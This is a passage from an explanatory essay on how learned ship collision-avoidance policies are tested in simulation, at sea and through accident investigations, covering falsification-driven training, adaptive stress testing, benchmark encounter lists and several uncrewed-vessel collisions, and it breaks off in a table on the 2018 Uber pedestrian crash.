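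Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these scores are not everyday error rates. The scores also do not show that people are more consistent than the models. Individual people got 91 percent of the original questions right, but they were not tested on the variants or on repeats of the same question.

The results are a reason for anyone testing a ship's software to run each encounter many times with small changes, such as a slightly different bearing or another vessel in the background. A policy that passes one version may fail another, even when a mariner would consider them the same encounter.

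## Ship encounters in simulation

In a simulator, a tester can choose an encounter, repeat it thousands of times and let the ships collide. A common test is to generate encounters at random and count the failures. The average can look good even if the policy fails badly in encounters that random sampling rarely produces. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, by Marlon Müller, Florian Finkeldei, Hanna Krasowski and two colleagues, measures how much a policy's results can differ between random encounters and these rarer ones. They trained one kind of policy on random encounters and another on encounters found by a search algorithm, then tested both kinds on both sets.

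### Traffic rules as a formula

The simulated sea contains only two power-driven vessels. Own ship has 20 minutes, in steps of 15 seconds, to reach a goal roughly 8 to 12 kilometres away. At each step the policy receives eleven numbers describing own ship's speed and rate of turn, the other vessel's distance, direction, speed and relative heading, and the goal's distance and direction. (Each of the three angles is given as a sine and a cosine.) The policy sets own ship's acceleration and the change in its rate of turn. The policy's network has a memory layer, so it can use information about how an encounter began. If the vessels come within 1,800 metres of each other, about one nautical mile, the run ends with a penalty.

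Müller and colleagues wrote the give-way rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. With their settings, the rule is roughly

$$\mathbf{G}\left(\text{encounter} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[60,135]}\,\text{turn} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[60,210]}\,\text{clear}\right).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in this interval", with the interval given in seconds. Once a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter has lasted a minute, own ship has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees and 150 seconds to get off the collision course. In crossing and head-on encounters, it must turn to starboard. The vessels count as being on a collision course only if they would come within 1,800 metres of each other in the next seven minutes. The COLREGs don't specify any of these numbers, so a policy that satisfies the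 formula obeys one interpretation of the rules.

The formula is either true or false for a given voyage, but a search algorithm also needs a measure of how close the policy came to breaking it. Müller and colleagues therefore compute a margin in seconds. If own ship turned 14 degrees instead of 20, it would need another 7 seconds at its maximum rate of turn, 0.86 degrees a second, so the margin would be −7. If it never turned, the margin would be about −23. When the rule requires two things at once, they use the smaller margin.

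### Searching for encounters that break the rule

A voyage without an encounter cannot break the rule, so the algorithm first has to create an encounter and then make the policy respond badly. It does this by minimising

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} M + \rho_{\text{in}} & \text{if no encounter arises,} \\ \rho_{\text{out}} & \text{if one does.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{in}}$ measures how far the voyage was from containing an encounter, and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ is the margin of own ship's response. $M$ is a large number that makes every voyage with an encounter score lower than every voyage without one. The algorithm varies the other vessel's acceleration and turning, simulates up to 320 voyages, and stops early if it finds a breach.

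The other vessel must obey the rules too, holding its course and speed in a crossing or overtaking encounter and turning to starboard in a head-on one. The algorithm therefore mainly controls how that vessel enters the encounter, and it can't succeed by making the vessel ram own ship.

In each round of training, the algorithm adds 16 new voyages to a pool of 1,024, replacing the oldest, and the policy trains on voyages drawn at random from the pool. As the policy improves, the algorithm has to find new weaknesses. Müller and colleagues tried three search algorithms, with similar results.

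For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy on random voyages. The two vessels started from the same ranges of positions, headings and speeds, but the other vessel's controls varied at random. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary policy over 90 runs and reused them for the search-trained policies, which if anything favoured the ordinary policy. There were two test sets of 10,000 voyages each, one random and one taken from the pools of the search-trained policies at many stages of training.

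| Measure | Ordinary policy | Search-trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| **Random test set** | | |
| Voyages in which an encounter triggered the rule | 21% | 33–38% |
| Triggered encounters in which the policy obeyed | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Voyages that reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| **Searched-out test set** | | |
| Voyages in which an encounter triggered the rule | 66% | 47–50% |
| Triggered encounters in which the policy obeyed | 35.9% | 72–73% |

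### Rare, difficult, or both?

The ordinary policy's compliance fell by 42 percentage points between the two sets, although both draw their starting states from the same ranges. A developer who checked only whether the starting speeds, bearings and distances were within the training limits would have found nothing unusual. The random process could probably produce the encounters that the search found, or ones very close to them, but so rarely that the policy got little practice with them. The approach paths could still differ in range, because the search algorithm could use the other vessel's full acceleration and turning, whereas the random process mostly makes small adjustments.

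Some of these encounters are also harder. The search-trained policies had practised on encounters from the same pools, yet their compliance fell by 17 or 18 points. If difficulty alone lowered the ordinary policy's compliance by as much, lack of practice would account for roughly the other 25 points of its drop. This division is rough because the algorithm had chosen the encounters to defeat earlier versions of the search-trained policies, not the ordinary one. A policy's own steering also affects which encounters arise, so the percentages for different policies refer to different encounters.

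On the random set, the search-trained policies obeyed the rule more often once an encounter triggered it, but they also got into more encounters, so the share of all voyages with a breach fell only from 4.3 percent to about 3.5 percent. On the searched-out set, the improvement was large by either measure, and the share of all voyages with a breach fell from 42 percent to about 13 percent.

The search-trained policies also reached the goal much less often on random voyages. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal. The time limit may have contributed, because own ship covers only 9 kilometres in 20 minutes at its starting speed, so a wide detour could easily make it late. On the searched-out set, each policy reached the goal in only 26 to 31 percent of voyages. Arriving late is better than colliding, but an owner would not accept a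 policy that misses its destination more than half the time. Müller and colleagues suggest pairing the policy with a safeguard that blocks rule-breaking actions.

### What recorded traffic leaves out

Müller and colleagues generated their encounters because critical ones are rare in recorded traffic. Recordings also have gaps because researchers choose which ships, waters and encounters to keep. Ishii and Tamaru (2026), in *Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation*, started from one week of AIS data off eastern Japan. They kept only ships at least 80 metres long, because fishing boats and other small vessels manoeuvre differently, and left out Tokyo Bay, where a traffic service influences how ships move. Most of the remaining ships were following the coast and few crossed at large angles, so they kept only pairs whose courses differed by 150 to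 210 degrees, which is head-on or nearly so.

Each choice suited the purpose of building simulated ships that react to own ship as real ones do. But the resulting data include no crossing encounters. They would leave out the worked example from the first section, in which one ship heads north and the other west, because the courses differ by 90 degrees. They would also leave out any encounter with a fishing boat.

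Ishii and Tamaru's data contained 821,972 samples, taken every 30 seconds while the place where the ships might collide was 1 to 7 miles ahead. At the average speed of 13.9 knots, a ship covers those 6 miles in 26 minutes, so a single approach can supply about 50 nearly identical samples. They split the samples at random into training and test sets and do not mention keeping each approach together. If they didn't, samples from the same approach ended up in both sets. Their model predicted on which side two ships would pass with 91 percent accuracy, against 64 percent for always guessing port to port, but it might do worse on data from a different week.

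Their data also show why reactive ships are worth simulating. Ships that follow Rule 14 pass port to port, but in 36 percent of the samples they passed starboard to starboard. Some were probably far enough apart sideways to pass safely without turning. According to the model, the two outcomes were equally likely when the possible collision point was only 0.12 miles to starboard of own ship's heading. A policy trained only with ships that follow Rule 14 exactly would be unprepared for starboard-to-starboard passes.

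Small craft such as sailing boats are missing from most AIS data because they don't have to carry a transmitter. The requirement covers ships above 300 tonnes on international voyages, cargo ships above 500 tonnes and all passenger ships, as summarised in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021).

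Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021), in *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, object that recorded traffic contains only encounters that have already happened. They instead list every quantity that can vary and sample its whole range. Their example has a 75-metre cargo ship, a 6-metre sailing boat and a 12-metre craft capable of 40 knots, all near a shore. It has 18 varying quantities, which cover speeds, directions, positions, wind, waves and current. They drew 10,000 combinations, spaced to cover the ranges evenly, and kept the dangerous ones. They then grouped these by risk score and picked one from each group as a test scenario.

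This method can produce encounters that no ship has recorded, but it samples few of the possible ones. Splitting each of the 18 quantities into a low half and a high half gives 262,144 combinations, and 10,000 samples can cover at most 4 percent of them. Testing one encounter per group also assumes that if the software handles that encounter, it will handle the rest of the group. The encounters that Müller and colleagues found by search give reason to doubt this, because small differences in how the ships approach each other may decide whether a policy obeys the rules.

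### Fixed lists of encounters

Many researchers test on the Imazu problems, a set of 22 ship encounters from 1987. According to *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024), own ship meets one other ship in cases 1 to 4, two in cases 5 to 11 and three in cases 12 to 22.

Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, trained a policy to steer a simulated 320-metre tanker, and it completed all 22 cases without a collision. They also tested two conventional methods. Under one, the tanker collided in cases 19 and 21, where two ships start close together. Under the other, it sometimes crossed ahead of another ship. The propeller speed was fixed, so the policy could only move the rudder, and in five cases it avoided the other ships with a long turn to starboard.

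The result shows skill, but the training closely resembled the test. In each training run, Waltz and Okhrin placed zero to three other ships and timed them to arrive near own ship's path at about the same moment. The Imazu problems also have one to three ships that would all meet own ship if nobody turned, and the sea was calm in both training and testing. The exact angles differed, but the test mostly measures how well the policy handles its training distribution. Their network accepts any number of ships, so they could have tested it on a new kind of situation by training with at most two other ships and holding back the eleven Imazu problems with three. They also created situations with several ships steered by learned policies, which differ more from training because the other ships react.

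A fixed list of test encounters can't measure novelty by itself, because the same 22 encounters may be new to one policy and routine for another, depending on their training data. The list could help measure novelty if developers also published how far each test encounter was from the nearest one in training. Without those distances, a pass is still good evidence of basic competence, and a failure is informative whatever the training data contained.

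The lists are also short. Even if the 22 encounters were a random sample of what a ship will meet, which they are not, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate is at most 12.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a list of 55, the limit is 5.3 percent.

The 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV cover head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships, and test whether the software resumes its voyage afterwards. In October 2026, MarineLink reported that Robosys had run its navigation software on them at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. The article reads as the company's own account. Its headline is that Robosys "validates" the software, but the text describes a test facility that will be able to validate such systems "once mature". MARIN scored the software on safety, predictability and compliance with the COLREGs, but the article doesn't include the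 scores. The extra trials with fishing vessels and traffic near the shore would be more interesting than the benchmark, because standard lists tend to omit those conditions.

Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025), in *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms*, criticise lists of test scenarios based on the COLREGs for assuming that every vessel complies. This criticism only partly applies to the Imazu problems. In case 4 the other ship should give way, but in the usual simulation it holds its course and speed, so own ship has to act. The Imazu problems therefore include a ship that fails to turn, but not one that turns the wrong way.

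Lee and colleagues built a new set of encounters from 19 real collisions in Korean waters between 2019 and 2023. They reconstructed the tracks of the two ships and of others nearby that may have affected the crews' decisions, then swapped the roles so that each ship in turn became own ship. The cases include speed changes, a current of 4.5 knots, visibility of one mile, and situations where the rules cannot be strictly applied. But they excluded collisions with fishing boats and pleasure craft, and cases with irregular AIS tracks, so this set has some of the same gaps as the traffic data. It also contains only encounters in which human crews failed to avoid a collision, and a policy may fail in different ones.

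### Letting an algorithm steer the other ships

Adaptive stress testing replaces the fixed list with a second policy, the tester, which learns to cause failures. *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* (Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, 2024) applied it to an earlier version of the navigation software for milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The software doesn't learn. It keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed, using estimates of their positions that it updates every four seconds.

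The tester sets the speed and heading of the other vessels and adds errors to the ferry's position estimates. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a collision,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a large bonus, $d$ is the distance by which the vessels missed each other, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the assumed probability of the tester's latest action $x$ in the situation $s$. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The tester therefore earns the most reward by finding a collision that requires few unlikely events.

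At first, most of the collisions the tester found involved another vessel driving into the stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues decided that the ferry's software was not at fault in these cases and stopped counting them. In 50,000 further runs, 9 percent ended in a collision when the tester received full information about the simulation, and 8.1 percent when it did not. A "collision" here means entering a safety zone that extends more than 20 metres around the other vessel.

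These percentages measure how good the tester is at causing collisions, so they don't show how often the ferry would collide in a real canal. In one case, a vessel heading west turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before impact, at more than six times the ferry's speed. In another, the ferry was between two vessels and about to pass behind one of them when that vessel changed course sharply, less than four seconds after the last update. The ferry's software was still using the old position. This second case is more instructive because a slow update could also cause trouble with a vessel whose crew behaves sensibly, and tests using only ships on straight courses would never reveal the problem.

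Vatle and colleagues acknowledge that the other vessels often behave irrationally, but conclude that the results increase confidence in the ferry. The results would justify this conclusion only if nearly all of the more than 4,000 collisions in each set of runs were implausible or unavoidable, but the researchers examined only a few closely.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to make the tester's ships more realistic. Their tester steers several ships by choosing their waypoints, and loses reward for abrupt changes of direction. They report that the trained tester works across different encounters, improves with further training, and can be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. But the tester is a learned policy, so it may do worse against a system it was not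 trained against. If it finds few collisions there, that may be because the system is safe or because the tester is unfamiliar with it.

### When the rules conflict

The steering rules describe encounters between two vessels, and a third vessel can make the rules impossible to satisfy. In the worked encounter, own ship is heading north at 12 knots and can clear the crossing target with a 30-degree turn to starboard. A third ship is then added on own ship's starboard quarter, 0.6 miles to the side and 0.76 miles behind, heading north at 18 knots. It is overtaking, so own ship must hold course and speed for it. If own ship makes the 30-degree turn, it will collide with the overtaking ship in six minutes.

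The overtaking ship also has the crossing target on its starboard side, and the two would pass within a quarter of a mile of each other. If the overtaking ship turns to starboard, it makes room for own ship to do the same, but own ship cannot count on that. An officer might call the other ships by radio, or slow down and rely on the exception in Rule 2 for immediate danger. The formula of Müller and colleagues includes neither option.

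The researchers limited their study to two vessels because, with more, a search algorithm could easily construct encounters in which every possible action breaks a rule, and they would learn nothing about the policy from those breaches. They argue that the field first needs a formal set of rules for several vessels that a ship can always satisfy, and that proving a ship can always satisfy them is difficult even for simplified ships.

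Studies with more ships often avoid the conflict between standing on and giving way. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* includes a simulation of six vessels, but the encounters it describes are two head-on pairs and one crossing pair, so no vessel appears to have contradictory duties. The reward of Waltz and Okhrin penalises a turn to port when another ship is head-on or crossing from starboard, and sums these penalties over all ships present. It has no penalty for changing course when own ship should stand on, apart from a small one for steering when the risk is low. Their policy is therefore trained only on the duty to give way, so the two duties never conflict.

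### Language models as navigators

A language model might do better in such cases because it can consider facts that nobody built into the inputs. *Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two language models. Conventional software first computes DCPA and TCPA and turns the sensor data into sentences. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ship encounters then recommends an action, and a 72-billion-parameter model reviews the recommendation.

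The training data came from 500 ships on 27 kilometres of coastal water. The data included 150,000 three-ship situations in which experienced captains had checked the decisions. From a smaller set of 5,000 encounters, the model learned to recognise four types, which did not include overtaking: head-on, crossing from port, and crossing from starboard at a small or a large angle.

Ma and colleagues describe about a dozen simulated runs, most of them standard encounters in which the other ships hold course and speed. Navigation-GPT avoided a collision in every run, but in one head-on encounter the ships passed 0.16 nautical miles (296 metres) apart, less than the 305-metre length of the simulated tanker. A dozen successful runs are also too few to establish that the system is reliable.

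In some runs, while own ship was avoiding other traffic, Ma and colleagues added a sentence saying that a large area of fishing nets had appeared to starboard. The smaller model still recommended a turn to starboard, which the COLREGs would normally require. The larger model rejected that turn and advised slowing down or stopping, although nobody had programmed that response. When the nets were both ahead and to starboard, it advised a turn to port.

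A policy that receives eleven numbers could not have responded to the nets. But the nets may have been missing only from the smaller model's training on ship encounters. The larger model had learned from a vast amount of text, which probably included warnings about fishing nets. The experiment also described the nets in a clear sentence, whereas on a real ship a camera would first have to detect them, possibly at night.

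Ma and colleagues also tested a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters on a three-ship encounter. When the model calculated the DCPA itself, it made errors and kept turning away from ships that were no longer a danger. When conventional software supplied the correct figures, it avoided both ships and resumed its course. Its main weakness in this encounter was therefore arithmetic, which other software can do. These models are old by current standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer such errors. A stronger test would give a current model encounters in which the rules conflict, repeat each encounter many times with small changes, and let the other ships react.

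## Sea trials and collision investigations

Simulators rely on assumptions about how a ship responds to its rudder, the current, the errors in the sensors and the delay between a command and the engine's response. A policy can do well in simulation by fitting those assumptions closely, then do badly on a real ship. Sea trials test for this directly. Collision investigations could add evidence from ordinary service if investigators can establish what the software did.

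Few researchers have tested a learned policy at sea. *Sim2Sea* lists some earlier tests on real craft, including a small surface vessel, a tiny spherical robot in a tank and a sailing boat in a basin. Its developers used a 17-ton vessel and believe theirs is the first success of its kind on a vessel that large.

### Training on simulated water

The developers trained the policy by reinforcement learning on two simulated maps, each 2 kilometres square. One has a coastline and fish farms that the vessel must not enter. On the other, the vessel must pass through a gap in a breakwater and reach an anchorage. Each map has three fixed obstacles and three moving ones, which follow random routes at constant speed and don't react to the vessel. At each step the policy chooses one of 18 headings. The reward function adds points for progress and arrival, and subtracts them for collisions, delay and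 passing too close to obstacles. It has no term for the COLREGs, so the policy doesn't learn who should give way.

The simulator gives each vessel mass and momentum, and models the forces from the hull, propeller and rudder separately. On one data-centre processor, it moved 65,536 vessels through 50 commands each in 0.028 seconds. If each command covers a second of sailing, as it did in the sea trial, the simulator produces almost four years of sailing per second of computing.

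A hand-written filter, which the developers call a mask, removes dangerous headings before the policy chooses one. It identifies them using velocity obstacles, which are sets of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vessel held its course and speed. The mask blocks a heading only if the collision would happen within a short time, for example five steps. At one step a second, two ships closing at 17 knots, as in the worked encounter, get 44 metres closer in that time. The mask therefore acts only at the last moment, and any earlier avoidance has to come from the policy.

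The developers compared this combination with two other learned policies, which used safety terms in their rewards instead of a mask, and with a classical planner that used velocity obstacles and no learning.

| Method | Success, coastline map | Success, port map |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with mask | 93% | 90% |
| Learned policy rewarded for obeying the COLREGs | 83% | 77% |
| Learned policy rewarded for heeding velocity obstacles | 77% | 47% |
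| Classical planner | 70% | 67% |

*Sim2Sea* describes ten test runs per map, but ten runs can't produce a success rate of 93 percent. All eight reported rates are consistent with 30 runs per map, perhaps ten for each of three training attempts. If so, the policy with the mask failed in 5 of 60 runs and the planner in 19 of 60, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But 28 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true success rate between 78 and 99 percent. Failures include running out of time as well as collisions.

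The classical planner is also a fairly weak baseline. It plans as if the vessel could change velocity instantly, and the developers attribute its failures to ignoring momentum and delays. Many conventional systems model the ship's motion, so outperforming this planner does not show that learning outperforms conventional software in general.

The policy was also tested on the two maps it had trained on, with new starting positions and new traffic. These success rates therefore measure performance on or very close to the training distribution, whereas the sea trial tested the policy in new conditions.

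### Varying the current in training

A boat moving at 10 knots through a 1-knot current from the side drifts 100 metres off its line for every kilometre it travels, enough to miss a gap in a breakwater. To stay on the line, it has to point about 6 degrees into the current. If every simulated voyage took place in still water, the policy would never have to learn this correction.

The developers used domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings at random so that the policy can't rely on any one version of them. They added small errors to the sensor readings and the steering commands, and gave each voyage its own current:

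$$v_{\text{current}} = A\,f(t)\,d_{\text{main}} + \epsilon\,d_{\text{random}}(t)$$

Each voyage has a newly drawn peak strength $A$ and main direction $d_{\text{main}}$. The factor $f(t)$ then varies between 0.8 and 1.0 during the voyage, and the last term adds a small disturbance that keeps changing direction. If $A$ is 2 knots, the main flow stays between 1.6 and 2 knots throughout.

Randomisation widens the training distribution in the hope that the real sea will fall inside it, but it doesn't teach a policy to extrapolate. The developers chose this form of current because the main direction near the shore often stays steady for short periods. The policy would still be unfamiliar with an eddy behind a breakwater, where the flow can reverse within a few boat lengths, and with a ship that reacts, because none of the simulated ships did.

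The policy has no instrument that measures the current, so it has to infer the current from recent observations. If the vessel has pointed north for ten seconds but moved slightly east of north, something is pushing it east. A single observation shows little of this drift, so the policy runs a sequence of past observations through a transformer and combines the result with an overhead picture of the chart and the surrounding traffic.

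### On the 17-ton vessel

The developers put the trained policies on the vessel without further training, using one policy for each map. The vessel can reach 32 knots but ran at a fixed 10 knots during the trials. The policy set a new heading every second, and a conventional controller operated the throttle and rudder. The vessel reached its goals along smooth tracks without a collision.

They then tried two altered versions. The first had trained without randomisation, and it kept swinging from side to side on the real vessel. The developers conclude that it had fitted itself to the simulator's ideal conditions and could not cope with real disturbances. The map and the vessel were the same and only the training differed, so this is direct evidence that unfamiliar conditions can make a learned policy perform worse at sea. However, the evidence consists of plotted tracks, and the developers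 don't say how many runs the tracks come from.

The second version, which had no memory of past observations, steered erratically. It collided even with the mask in place, because the mask assumes that the vessel will move in a straight line in whatever direction the policy picks. This failure is harder to interpret because a version without memory had already scored worse in simulation. The policy may have been poor to begin with, and the move to real water may only have exposed its flaws.

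Those collisions damaged nothing, presumably because the obstacles existed only in software. The fixed obstacles and coastline in the sea trials were virtual copies of the simulated maps, placed over open water. The policy received data on real ships through AIS. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin, watched the camera feeds and could take over at any moment.

The virtual coastline made the trial safe but kept the layout familiar, so the trial is good evidence only about changes in the water, the hull and the sensor errors. The software already had the exact position of every fixed hazard, so the policy didn't have to find a rock or an unlit buoy. A smooth track past a few ships at 10 knots also doesn't show how the policy would handle the rare encounters that Müller and colleagues had to search for in simulation. A 17-ton boat turns far more quickly than a tanker, so the same delay or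 wrong heading would have much worse consequences for a tanker.

### A research boat on Lake Erie

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 14-metre motor boat ran over an uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie, a few miles off Monroe, Michigan. The research boat, a SeaTrac SP-48 belonging to NOAA, was shaped like a surfboard and less than 5 metres long. It jammed in one of the motor boat's propellers and was a total loss. The motor boat's operator was thrown to the deck and had minor injuries.

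The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in October 2026. According to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026), the research boat was in a mode called "adapted hold", which returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) from its station. The NTSB found that the boat "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action". Because the boat had no means of choosing an avoiding action, the collision cannot have resulted from a learned policy choosing the wrong one.

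A pilot on shore was supposed to supply the missing judgement. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that the pilot was working from home and that the uncrewed boat's navigation cameras were off. The motor boat approached at about 20 knots, so a pilot who saw it one nautical mile away would have had three minutes to react, which might have been enough. The NTSB found that the pilot's monitoring was passive and insufficient for an area with regular boat traffic.

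The motor boat's operator, who had six decades of experience, had little chance of seeing the research boat. The research boat stood about a foot out of the water among three-foot waves, and its fibreglass hull would have returned little radar energy. It also had no way to sound a warning. The motor boat was using neither radar nor AIS, which is legal for a boat of its size. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the motor boat's radar mast was folded down.

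A better autonomous system would not necessarily have prevented the collision. A policy like the one trained on Singapore's AIS records would have had no input from the motor boat, because the boat wasn't transmitting. To avoid the collision, the research boat would have needed a camera or radar that could detect a fast boat in waves, and enough speed to get clear. The NTSB's recommendations focus on making vessels like the research boat easier to detect and matching the monitoring to how much each vessel can do by itself.

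### Two navy accidents and the label "AI"

In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats off California. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it that August. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as probably Saronic's and the moving one as probably BlackSea's, based on the footage.

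A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water but was unhurt. The Maritime Executive attributes the acceleration to someone sending "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

One anonymous person with direct knowledge of both accidents told Reuters that they resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. No other published explanation covers both accidents. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied software that controlled some of the vessels, but did not answer questions about the pause or the causes of the accidents.

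The collision off California invites a story about unfamiliar inputs. Boats in a test like this normally keep moving, so a learned system might never have trained on one that stops dead in front of it, and might have predicted that it would move on. The models that generated videos of moving balls made that type of mistake. But there are other explanations:

- The second boat may have been following a preset route with its collision avoidance switched off.
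- It may have had an out-of-date position for the stalled boat because a message didn't arrive.
- An operator may have sent it there.

The anonymous account mentions communication failures, which would best fit the second explanation. It does not mention a learned model, and no published evidence establishes that one was steering.

An incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nevertheless lists both accidents as AI failures. Its entry, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), refers to "multiple AI-related malfunctions". The entry is labelled as written by software, and the database warns that its contents are not the OECD's official views. The entry counts the boats as AI systems because they navigate and make decisions autonomously, a definition that also covers the Trondheim ferry's hand-written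 software.

A broad definition may be sensible for a monitor meant to catch anything relevant, but its entries can't all be counted as failures of a learned model. An engine that starts because a person sent the wrong command, for example, is not evidence of how neural networks extrapolate.

### A collision in a wind farm

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* collided with an uncrewed survey boat, X18, in the Greater Gabbard wind farm off the east coast of England. *Iceni Legend* is 22 metres long and was heading to a wind turbine with six people aboard. X18 was 4.6 metres long, weighed 840 kilograms and was carrying out an underwater survey. *Iceni Legend* took on water through its damaged port bow but returned to port unaided, and nobody was hurt. X18 sank, and its wreck is still on the seabed.

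These facts come from the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) by the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the British counterpart of the NTSB for accidents at sea. MAIB has finished investigating and is drafting the full report, which will go to the parties for 30 days of comment. The interim report doesn't give a cause or state whether X18 was following a programmed survey line, taking commands from a pilot on shore or steering itself.

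CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme for seafarers, has published what is probably an account of the same accident, *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. It names neither vessel, but the vessel types, the location near a wind farm, the sinking and the damage to the surviving vessel all match. CHIRP puts the main blame on the crewed vessel. The crew were reportedly heading into the sun's reflection and did not see the low boat ahead, and CHIRP doubts that they were using radar and AIS properly. MAIB also records a low sun, under clear skies. But CHIRP's account is based on a submitted report, not a formal investigation, and it includes little about what the uncrewed boat did to avoid the collision.

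The damage doesn't show which vessel should have given way. Contact between X18's starboard side and the port bow of *Iceni Legend* would fit a crossing in which X18 had the other vessel to starboard and had to keep clear, but it would also fit other approaches. The roles may have been reversed, because under the COLREGs a vessel whose survey work limits its ability to manoeuvre has priority over an ordinary power-driven one. A policy that received only positions, courses and speeds would have had the same difficulty, because it would also need to know what work each vessel was doing to decide correctly.

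### What would count as a documented failure

None of these accidents is a documented case of a learned model failing on an unfamiliar input. To document one, an investigator would have to establish four things:

1. A learned component chose the manoeuvre, or supplied the information on which other software or a person acted.
2. A record survives of the inputs it received.
3. Its output was wrong for those inputs. A correct command that reached the rudder too late is a different fault.
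4. The inputs were unlike the training data, and the same component gives correct outputs for similar inputs that are familiar.

The Lake Erie case does not meet the first condition, and nobody has published enough about the California and wind farm cases to tell whether they do. The second condition would be difficult to establish in any case, because the research boat's video recording was off and whatever data X18 stored on board sank with it, although an operator on shore may hold copies of some of the data.

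The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires access to the training data and a working copy of the software. With both, an investigator could use the method of the experiments that withhold part of the data. If a learned policy had been steering the second boat off California, the investigator could replay the recorded approach, first with the other boat stopped and then with it moving at an ordinary speed. If the policy avoided the moving boat every time and hit the stopped one every time, it probably failed because the other boat was stopped. The investigator could then search the training data for stopped boats to learn whether the situation was new to the policy or one it had often met.

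Accident reports are written to prevent further accidents, and investigators can usually do that well without explaining how a model behaves outside its training distribution. On Lake Erie, a brighter hull and a pilot who watched the cameras would have helped whatever software was aboard.

### Why the record is so thin

There are still few uncrewed vessels. X18 was one of 31 that its operator, XOCEAN, was running in 2025, according to Riviera (2025), a shipping news publisher. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that the US Coast Guard's 2026 trial on the Great Lakes used six, which mostly collected weather data and watched traffic. To show with 95 percent confidence that its vessels collide less than once in 100,000 hours, an operator would need about 300,000 hours without a collision. A fleet of 31 sailing day and night would take 13 months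 to reach that total.

Even then, the result would mostly describe quiet water. If the fleet spent one hour in fifty in dense traffic, it would have only 6,000 hours there. With no collisions in those hours, the operator could rule out only collision rates above one per 2,000 hours. Most of these hours might not involve a learned policy either, and an accident-free year without one is not evidence that learned policies are safe.

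Human supervision further reduces the evidence of software errors. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that American law generally presumes a crew on board and in control. In the trial of the 17-ton vessel, the operator was there to take over before an error caused an accident. If an operator catches 95 of every 100 dangerous errors, only five will appear in the accident record. Anyone studying the software would learn more from the 95 that were caught, but operators of uncrewed vessels rarely publish records of every takeover with the sensor data that preceded it. Accidents also depend as much on the supervision as on the software, as on Lake Erie, where nobody was watching the cameras.

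Investigation reports, when they appear at all, take a long time. The NTSB published its findings on the Lake Erie collision after 26 months, and a year after X18 sank there was only a two-page interim report. Developers can retrain a policy many times in two years, so even a report that traced a collision to a learned model might describe a version that no vessel still uses.

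## Failures of deployed systems on roads and in hospitals

Automated cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and hospitals keep both the X-rays that a model reads and the diagnoses that doctors reached. Investigators can therefore study failures in these settings in more detail than they can study vessel collisions. However, not all of the best-known cases were failures on unfamiliar inputs.

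### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software labelled her and what path it predicted for her.

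| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
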